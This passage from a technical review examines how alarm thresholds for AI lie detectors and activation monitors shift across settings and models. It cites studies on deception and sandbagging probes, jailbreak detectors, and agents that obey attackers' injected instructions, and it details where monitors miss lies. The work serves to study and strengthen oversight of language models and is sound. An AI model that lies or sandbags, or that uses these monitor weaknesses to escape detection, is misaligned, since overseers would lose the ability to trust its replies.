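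Reweighting makes the calibration set less informative than you would expect from its size. If the old set has 1,000 honest replies, only 100 are denials, and about two of those score above 3.56. The new threshold therefore depends almost entirely on the scores of the two or three highest-scoring denials. If the old set contained no denials, no weighting could compensate for their absence.

The method also assumes that the same input is as likely to be a lie in the new setting as in the old one. That may hold when one model is given a new mix of topics, but it is hard to defend when the model changes, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. In the data that Goyal and colleagues used, lies make up 39% of Mistral's denials that it knows the answer to a hazardous question, 48% of Llama's and 92% of Qwen's. The same denial is therefore not equally likely to be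 a lie for every model, although the way the dataset was put together may explain some of the difference.

Including activations among the inputs might capture what the model believes, but activations from two different models don't occupy the same space, so there may be no overlap to base the weights on. Reweighting can make the threshold suit the new mix, but it doesn't change the detector's scores, so it can't improve how the detector ranks replies. There seem to be no published tests of reweighting or fixed-share flagging on lie detectors.

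### Making scores comparable before setting a threshold

The methods so far use the scores the detector already produces. Training the detector differently might prevent some of the movement.

The obvious option is to train on broader data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a truthfulness probe trained on all the domains in the study did about as well in each as the best individual probe. That helps a user who can collect examples from every domain, but it doesn't show how the probe would do in a domain missing from the training data. On domains left out of training, Al Zami and colleagues raised the AUC by training on several datasets, while Cooney and colleagues got slightly worse balanced accuracy from more varied training data.

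The kind of variety in the training data may matter more than the amount, so adding topics may do little if every example uses the same instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the later version of the study on targeted instruction pairs, reports that the choice of facts in the training data explained only 2.5% of the differences in AUC between probes, far less than the instructions to be honest or deceptive did.

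Even the small gain from choosing a single better probe, mentioned earlier, required some new labels, because the researchers selected that probe using 150 labelled replies from three of the test datasets. They didn't test whether any of their probes could keep the same threshold across datasets.

A user who follows the advice to run a separate probe for each threat also has to set several thresholds. The study covers 16 types of deception. If each type has its own probe with an FPR of 1%, the chance that an honest reply triggers at least one alarm could be from 1% to 16%, depending on how much the probes' false alarms overlap.

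Removing features that are specific to the training data is more promising in theory. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If a new setting changes the average of input *j* by δ_*j*, and the probe gives that input a weight of *w_j*, the average score changes by

*w*₁δ₁ + *w*₂δ₂ + … + *w_n*δ_*n*

Dropping an input removes its term from the sum. If the dropped inputs account for most of the change between settings, the scores will shift less and a fixed threshold will be more likely to work. But the terms can have opposite signs, so dropping an input that was offsetting others can make the shift larger.

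*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tests using a language model's ratings, described earlier, to choose which components of the activations to keep. The researchers kept the 19 of 100 components that got the top score in two rounds and trained a new probe on them.

This raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold with a 1% FPR would catch 26% of the deceptive reports, up from 6%, but only 4% of the sandbagging, up from 3%. Those figures assume a threshold set on the new data. The study reports only AUC, which doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount, so its results don't show whether the shift between experiments shrank, grew or disappeared.

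A simpler selection rule, which kept the components that the original probe weighted most heavily, worked less well and gave no real improvement over using all the activations. The weights are therefore a poor guide to which features will carry over, even though they are the most obvious thing to check without new labels.

To make activations comparable across models, Alpman and Altun ran 600 unlabelled sentences through two models and found the rotation that best lined up their activations. They then applied the rotation to probes trained on the first model to get probes for the second. On tasks where the right label depends only on the text, such as recognising unsafe prompts, the best of these probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUC of probes trained on the second model.

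They did less well at predicting *sycophancy*, which is when a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for one kind of probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 for another. On one shared set of prompts, nearly all of the smaller fall came from differences in behaviour, because a prompt that made one model give in often didn't make the other do so. Lying also depends on both the model and the prompt, so a probe for lies may have the same problem.

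The rotation did not remove the need for suitable calibration data either, as their test on safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones showed.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests a different approach on probes for unsafe content, describing each text by its similarity to a shared set of anchor examples. At an FPR of 10%, probes trained on the monitored model caught 82% of the unsafe content in one dataset, while transferred probes caught 55%. A calibration step that used only other models raised the latter figure to about 64%. The gap between original and transferred probes was larger on this measure than on AUC, so a transferred probe with a good AUC can still catch much less unsafe content at the thresholds people would use. Because the FPR was fixed at 10% on the new model, these results don't show how an unchanged threshold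 would have performed.

### Which assumptions are plausible for lies

Researchers have tested few of these methods on lie detectors, and most of the tests measured only AUC. The methods below are therefore ordered by how plausible their assumptions seem when the user doesn't know exactly what has changed, from most to least plausible.

| Method | What has to be true | When that is plausible for lies | Evidence |
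|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a fixed share | Lies still rank near the top | The AUC has held up in similar settings | No tests on lie detectors |
| Train on broader data or selected features | The features that matter still indicate lying | The new lies resemble some of the training lies | Higher AUC in some tests, slightly lower balanced accuracy in another; no separate test of threshold transfer |
| Standardise the scores | The mix of lies and honest replies is the same | A new version of the model handles the same requests and lies are rare | Mostly small AUC changes when applied to inputs; threshold transfer untested |
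| Reweight old labelled replies | The same input is equally likely to be a lie | One model faces a new mix of familiar topics | No tests on lie detectors |
| Correct the base rate | Lies and honest replies each keep their old scores | Only the frequency of lying has changed | Better accuracy on other classification tasks; no tests on lie detectors |

Fixed-share flagging comes first partly because it guarantees only how many replies people will read. What they find can later be used as labels. Base-rate correction comes last because it assumes that the scores haven't shifted, and users usually want a new threshold when they suspect a shift.

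A user who does know what has changed should choose a method that suits the change. If the same model now gets more medical questions and fewer legal ones, reweighting by topic is better than standardising, because the user can count the topics without labelling any lies. If a developer replaces the model but the requests stay the same, it makes more sense to run the same ordinary prompts through both versions and compare the scores. That removes differences in the prompts, but the user still has to assume that the new version doesn't lie more often in reply.

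## Testing whether the threshold holds

However a user sets a threshold, the direct way to find out whether it carries over is to apply it unchanged to a setting that played no part in choosing it, and count the errors. A single test could mislead, because that setting may be unusually easy or hard. A user who has labelled replies from several settings can give each of them a turn:

1. Leave one setting out.
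2. Set the threshold on the other settings, by the same rule as in real use. If the detector's training data include the missing setting, retrain it without them.
3. Freeze the threshold and apply it to the missing setting.
4. Record the FPR and TPR there, with confidence intervals.
5. Repeat for every setting.

Suppose there is a third setting, C, where all scores are one point higher than in A and one point lower than in B. The user wants an FPR of 1%, sets each threshold on a large pool of honest replies from two settings, and tests it on 500 honest replies and 100 lies from the third. Typical results would be:

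| Setting left out | Threshold | FPR (95% interval) | TPR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.08 | 0% (0% to 0.7%) | 14% (8% to 22%) |
| B | 3.08 | 14% (11% to 17%) | 97% (91% to 99%) |
| C | 4.05 | 0.2% (0.01% to 1.1%) | 48% (38% to 58%) |

The AUC is 0.983 in every setting, and the average FPR is 4.7%. Yet in B, one honest reply in seven raises an alarm, and in A, the detector misses six lies in seven. Neither problem is visible from the AUC or the average FPR, so it is important to report the worst FPR and the worst TPR, which may come from different settings.

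With many small settings, the worst one will probably look bad by chance. If 20 settings each have 100 honest replies and a true FPR of exactly 1%, there is an 81% chance that at least one shows 3% or more. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of models that predict heart disease, recommends statistical methods that separate such noise from real differences between hospitals. Medical researchers have long tested models by leaving out one hospital at a time. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends this over a single split between hospitals because it uses all the data and shows how much performance varies.

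Shuffling all the replies and splitting them at random is a much easier test. In the example, it would give an FPR of about 1%, because every part would contain the same mix of A, B and C. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of detectors for flawed reasoning, split its questions this way into five parts, each with the same mix of datasets. Thresholds set for an FPR of 5% gave FPRs between 4.5% and 5.1% on questions that had not been used to set them. This is good evidence that the thresholds work on new questions from the same datasets, but it does not show whether they would work on a new dataset.

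Probes can perform much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to recognise malicious prompts. For a Llama model, the AUC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 when the probe had seen nothing from the test dataset. On six datasets, leaving the whole dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 percentage points. Eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so an AUC can't be calculated for any of them alone. They could still be used to test a threshold, because measuring the FPR requires only harmless prompts and measuring the TPR requires only malicious ones.

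Leaving datasets out can also reveal that a detector's scores aren't comparable across datasets. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), a small neural-network probe had an average AUC of 0.844 within the left-out datasets, but only 0.747 when the researchers pooled its scores across them. A single threshold would probably have worked badly. Part of the problem may be that the pooled scores came from separately trained versions of the probe, whereas a user could train one detector and keep it.

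The test is harder when the left-out setting differs more from the others. If two settings use the same subject model with slightly different prompts, leaving out only one of them is a weak test of how the threshold will perform on a new model, so the user should leave out both. The honest replies in the left-out setting also have to differ from those in the remaining settings. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) set thresholds on all but one family of attacks and tested them on the missing family, with benign prompts in both stages. This tests whether a threshold catches a new kind of attack, but not whether it keeps its FPR on a new kind of benign prompt. Even a demanding version of the test can't show that a threshold will hold in settings unlike any in the collection.

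### How much of the error comes from the threshold

A frozen threshold may do badly because it is in the wrong place or because the detector can't separate lies from honest replies. Speaker recognition evaluators tell these apart by calculating the weighted error rate at the threshold fixed in advance, then subtracting the lowest weighted error rate that any threshold could have reached on the same data.

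With both error rates weighted equally, A's threshold of 1.5 gives an average error of 34.6% in setting B, while the best threshold for B gives 6.7%. The misplaced threshold therefore accounts for 27.9 percentage points of the error, and a better detector could remove at most the other 6.7. By the same measure, and under the bell-curve assumption, the threshold caused about two thirds of the average error of the reply probe with an AUC of 0.950 in EleutherAI's competition.

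The excess can be much larger when errors are weighted realistically. If 0.1% of replies are lies and a missed lie is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best threshold in A is 2.27. In B, that threshold flags 39% of honest replies. Over a million replies, its errors are as bad as about 394,000 false alarms, compared with 34,900 for B's own best threshold and 100,000 for using no detector. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer, 2021) reports the same problem in real systems. Speaker verifiers can make worse decisions than chance when their thresholds were set on recordings unlike the new ones, although most would do reasonably well with a threshold set on the new recordings.

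To fix this, they made the conversion from scores to likelihood ratios depend on the length of the recording and other features that the system extracts automatically. After training on varied datasets, this method gave better-calibrated scores on several datasets left out of training, some of them very different. A lie detector could perhaps use reply length and prompt format in the same way, but it would need training on labelled lies from many settings.

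NIST (2024), the US standards institute, makes this comparison in its speaker-recognition evaluations. Entrants submit a log-likelihood ratio for each recording, and NIST applies thresholds that follow from the stated costs and base rates, so nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. It calculates the cost separately for groups such as recordings in a different language, then averages across the groups. It also calculates the minimum cost achievable with one threshold for all the groups.

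For lie detectors, finding the minimum error separately in each setting is more informative. In the example with A and B, a shared threshold of 2.5 has an average error of 15.7%. No other shared threshold does better, so the excess is zero by NIST's method, but separate thresholds would reduce the average error to 6.7%. In small samples, the minimum is also too low because it is measured on the same replies used to choose the threshold, so even a perfectly placed threshold will seem to have some excess error.

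*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter for language models, reports a different measure of transfer: the standard deviation of the distances between the shared threshold and the thresholds that would give the target FPR on each data source. The calculation needs no malicious examples, so a user could do it with honest replies alone. But it measures distance in score units, and a distance of one point may cause many errors or hardly any. A standard deviation also ignores any distance that all the sources share, so a threshold far too strict for every source could still get a perfect result of zero.

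### A transfer table from factuality scoring

Few published tables show how thresholds transfer. One of the clearest is in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), which studies ways to find factual mistakes in long answers. These may be honest mistakes rather than lies. The paper's scorers rate how likely each claim or sentence is to be true, mostly by checking whether the model gives the same information when it answers again.

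For answers by Llama 4 Maverick, each threshold was chosen on half of one dataset and tested on the other half and on a second dataset. One dataset consists of biographies and the other covers science and geography. Performance is measured by F1, which combines precision and the share of true statements kept; higher is better. The two rows for keeping everything show the approximate F1 of accepting every statement, calculated from the share that were true.

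| Scorer | Biographies: own threshold | Biographies: other dataset's threshold | Science: own threshold | Science: other dataset's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims: support in other answers | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Claims: graph closeness | 0.847 | 0.827 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| Claims: follow-up questions | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| *Claims: keep everything* | *0.814* | – | *0.847* | – |
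| Sentences: support in other answers | 0.625 | 0.576 | 0.699 | 0.681 |
| Sentences: best match in other answers | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.699 | 0.666 |
| Sentences: follow-up questions | 0.605 | 0.598 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| *Sentences: keep everything* | *0.583* | – | *0.702* | – |

Bouchard and colleagues found that moving a threshold between datasets never reduced performance by more than 0.049. They conclude that people can set a threshold in one domain and use it in another with little loss if they keep the same scorer.

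That conclusion looks too generous when compared with the results for accepting every claim. The thresholds for the claim scorer based on follow-up questions transferred perfectly, but its F1 is the same as for accepting every claim, so those thresholds may have rejected almost nothing. On biographies, checking claims against other answers raised F1 from about 0.814 to 0.840, but with the threshold from the science dataset F1 was 0.812, so the gain disappeared. On science and geography, no scorer clearly beat accepting every claim, even with its own threshold.

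Thresholds did much worse when moved between scorers. On biographies, the sentence scorer that looks for support in other answers had an F1 of 0.625 with its own threshold and 0.403 with one taken from the follow-up questions. For the best-match scorer, the same swap lowered F1 from 0.601 to 0.312. Scores from different scorers fall differently on the scale, so anyone who replaces a detector also has to replace its threshold.

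### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao's audit, the source of the earlier figures on grouped attempts, is the most thorough published test of alarm thresholds on a language model's activations. It covers risky inputs, refusals and failures by AI agents, but not lies. Gao set false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%, with the 95% confidence guarantee described earlier, and froze the thresholds before testing. To count as useful, a monitor also had to catch at least 80% of the positive cases, though Gao doesn't claim that this target suits every use.

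The audit asks whether there are enough independent safe cases to set a threshold at all, whether any threshold within the limit catches much, and whether the threshold carries over from the calibration cases to the test cases. In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that sees only text and other visible information, one that reads activations, and a joint monitor that combines them. These are the results for the joint monitor:

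| What the monitor predicts | Safe calibration cases | AUC | 5% limit: FPR and TPR | 10% limit: FPR and TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| The model will refuse | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| An agent will obey an attacker's instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| A browser agent's task will fail | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

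The browser-agent setting had too few safe cases for the audit to set either threshold. A guarantee needs at least 59 safe cases for the 5% limit and 29 for the 10% limit. Software that treats a missing threshold as infinitely high will report no false alarms, and Gao warns against counting that as a success.

With high-stakes requests, the FPR stayed well below both limits, but the monitor caught only 64% of the positive cases at the stricter one. More calibration data would probably have raised that figure. With only 69 calibration cases, Gao had to use the highest score of any safe case as the threshold to meet the guarantee, which gave an FPR of 0.7% instead of 5%. The monitor caught 74% at an FPR of 2.3%, so it would have caught at least that many at exactly 5%.

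More data would have helped less with refusals. Even without the safety margin, the threshold for a 5% limit gave the activation monitor a TPR of only 75%. Some requests in this test were also in the training data, but removing them made little difference. On the 762 new requests, the joint monitor caught 71% at the 5% limit.

For hijacked agents, the thresholds meant to keep false alarms within 10% did not carry over. They flagged between 18.7% and 20.0% of the safe cases, depending on the monitor. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%. The text-only monitor also failed, so activations weren't the cause. With thresholds set for a 5% limit, the activation and joint monitors raised no false alarms on the same 75 safe cases. Users therefore need to test the exact threshold they plan to use, because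 a nearby one may produce a very different false alarm rate.

The earlier result, in which a monitor with an AUC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% limit, comes from this test. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the gap, since only the catch rate is for grouped attempts. But grouping matters in practice. At the 5% limit, the text-only monitor caught 36% of unsafe cases with one attempt per case and 5% with ten, because false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts and push the threshold up.

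The averages also hid differences between the agents' environments. At the 5% limit, every correct alarm came from tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program. The text-only monitor had an FPR of 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

At the 5% limit, adding activations to the text-only monitor raised the TPR by 26 percentage points on high-stakes requests and by 11 on refusals, so Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors are useless. The evidence about agents is more limited because that test had 38 unsafe cases, two short of the minimum Gao had set beforehand, and covered only one kind of attack and one layer of one model. Gao had also seen earlier results on the first two benchmarks before designing the audit, and didn't choose the four tasks at random. The audit therefore can't show how often monitors fail in general, and it doesn't measure the burden of alarms on the people who handle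 them.

### Is AUC still worth reporting?

In one of Gao's experiments, choosing a monitor by AUC would have meant picking the one that did worse at the 10% FPR limit. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to rank replies well only in the part of the curve where the FPR is below 10%. The AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit the TPR rose from 78% to 81% and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result was exploratory and came from test data that Gao had already examined. A version aimed at the 5% limit failed, lowering the TPR from 72% to 57%.

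The main argument for AUC is that people can use it to compare detectors without agreeing on what the detectors are for. One user may face a base rate of 10% and another 0.01%, so they need different thresholds. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a guide to software for evaluating speaker recognition, points out that early in development people usually care about a system's potential to make good decisions, not its calibration. It uses minimum cost to measure that potential, but the argument also supports AUC.

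AUC can also show that no threshold will be good enough. A detector with a TPR of *t* at an FPR of *f* must have

*t* × (1 − *f*) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − *f* × (1 − *t*)

Catching 80% of lies at an FPR of 1% therefore requires an AUC of at least 0.79. With an AUC of 0.75, the median for both of Cooney and colleagues' probes on the model organisms, no threshold can achieve this, however the scores are distributed. A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a suitable threshold exists. A detector with an AUC of 0.99 may catch no lies at an FPR of 1% if the highest-scoring 1% of honest replies score higher than every lie.

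The AUC averages over thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, 2011) shows that it corresponds to the expected loss under one particular way of choosing thresholds. Suppose half the replies are lies and a user flags the highest-scoring replies, choosing the share to flag uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. The average balanced accuracy is then exactly 1/4 + AUC/2. If a monitor can flag only 1% of replies, how well the detector would do when flagging half of them matters little.

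Tehabsim and colleagues found that their main jailbreak detector on Llama-3 had an AUC of 0.918 for one family of attacks but caught only 0.2% of them at the 5% limit. Of 16 combinations of detector and model, 11 had at least one large family of attacks with an AUC of 0.85 or more and a TPR below 20%. In other cases, the AUC helped identify a different problem. A second detector on Llama-3 had an AUC of 0.09 for the same family, so changing its threshold would not have helped.

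They also repeated the evaluation with different random samples of the examples the main detector uses for comparison. On Mistral, the share of these attacks the detector caught ranged from 0% to 100%, although its average AUC stayed fairly stable. A single run can therefore give a misleading TPR even if its AUC is typical.

AUC should stay in papers on lie detection, but as one figure among several. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the realised FPR on realistic traffic and the TPR for each kind of attack at a stated limit. For a lie detector, a useful results table would include, for every setting:

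- the threshold, the rule and data that produced it, and whether it applies to replies or conversations;
- the realised FPR and TPR, with the number of honest replies and lies behind them;
- the actual and minimum cost for at least one plausible base rate;
- the AUC, calculated within the setting.

Researchers could also publish the labelled scores. Readers with other costs could then work out the errors at their own thresholds.

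### Keeping a threshold in use

A threshold that passes these tests can still fail later, when the requests or the model change. The easiest check is to track the alarm rate. A 1% alarm rate on 100,000 replies a day gives about 1,000 alarms. If the replies were independent, chance alone would rarely move the daily count by more than 100. Real traffic varies more, so it is better to compare each day's count with the normal variation of past weeks.

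The alarm rate barely changes if the detector starts missing rare lies, so someone also has to read a random sample of the replies that raised no alarm. Showing with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of unflagged replies are lies requires about 3,000 labelled replies with no lies among them. Even then, up to 100 lies a day could go undetected. Most users will have to build up such a sample over weeks and read a larger share of the replies just below the threshold, weighting the results as described earlier.

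A model update is a good reason to retest the threshold, even if the alarm rate hasn't changed. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for harmful requests, high-stakes requests, private information and refusals on two small open models, then altered the models but not the probes. Compressing the models by storing their numbers less precisely lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

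The probes lost more TPR at strict FPR limits than the small changes in AUC suggested. For high-stakes requests, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, but the median TPR at an FPR of 1% fell by 12 percentage points. Duan measured the TPR at a given FPR, not the errors at the old thresholds, which could have been worse if the scores had also shifted. Realigning the new model's activations with the old ones, without labels, repaired all 111 damaged probes in the repair test. None of the probes was built to detect lies, but the results suggest collecting new honest replies after any fine-tuning, resetting the threshold, and checking the TPR on labelled lies before relying on the detector again.

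Some methods adjust the threshold continuously. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed one for prediction intervals that also works for alarms. The user keeps a calibration set but changes the FPR at which the threshold aims. After each honest reply,

new target = old target + γ × (α − *e*)

where α is the desired FPR, γ is the step size, and *e* is 1 if the reply raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't. With α at 1% and γ at 0.005, a false alarm lowers the target by 0.495 percentage points, and an honest reply without an alarm raises it by 0.005. The two balance when one honest reply in 100 raises an alarm.

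The long-run average FPR then slowly approaches 1%, however the scores change. With these values, the average is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of that rate only after about 20,000 honest replies. Larger steps speed this up but make the threshold fluctuate more. Even with a step size of 0.005, three false alarms in quick succession push the target below zero, and the detector then raises no alarms for roughly the next hundred honest replies, whatever the model says.

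The method also needs feedback on which replies were honest. When lies are rare, reviewers can check only the alarms, and the user can assume that all other replies were honest. But if reviewers mistake convincing lies for honest replies, each mistake raises the threshold and makes similar lies harder to catch. The method also does not prevent the TPR from falling, and the FPR can average 1% over time while being high in one setting and almost zero in others.

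Sometimes an auditor should give no verdict. Gao's audit gave none when there were too few calibration cases, and an auditor should do the same if nobody has tested the detector on replies like the ones in question. If an untested detector doesn't flag a reply, that isn't evidence that the reply is honest.

A user can also set two thresholds and withhold a verdict on replies that score between them. In setting A, the detector might raise an alarm above 2.33, which 1% of honest replies exceed, and clear a reply only below 1.36, where 5% of lies fall. It would then give no verdict on 8% of honest replies and 20% of lies. Those replies would go to a slower check, because treating them as cleared would let the lies among them through.

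A test of a carried-over threshold should report the share of cases left without a verdict alongside the error rates, because that share can change even when the error rates don't. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) applied the same threshold for withholding answers to a model that saw 18 frames of each video and then to one that saw six. About 9% of the answers given were wrong in both cases, but the share of questions answered fell from 64% to 54%.

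That share can also serve as a warning. If the two thresholds from A were applied in B, 37% of honest replies would raise an alarm and another 37% would get no verdict, up from 8%. A user could notice both changes without labelling any replies.
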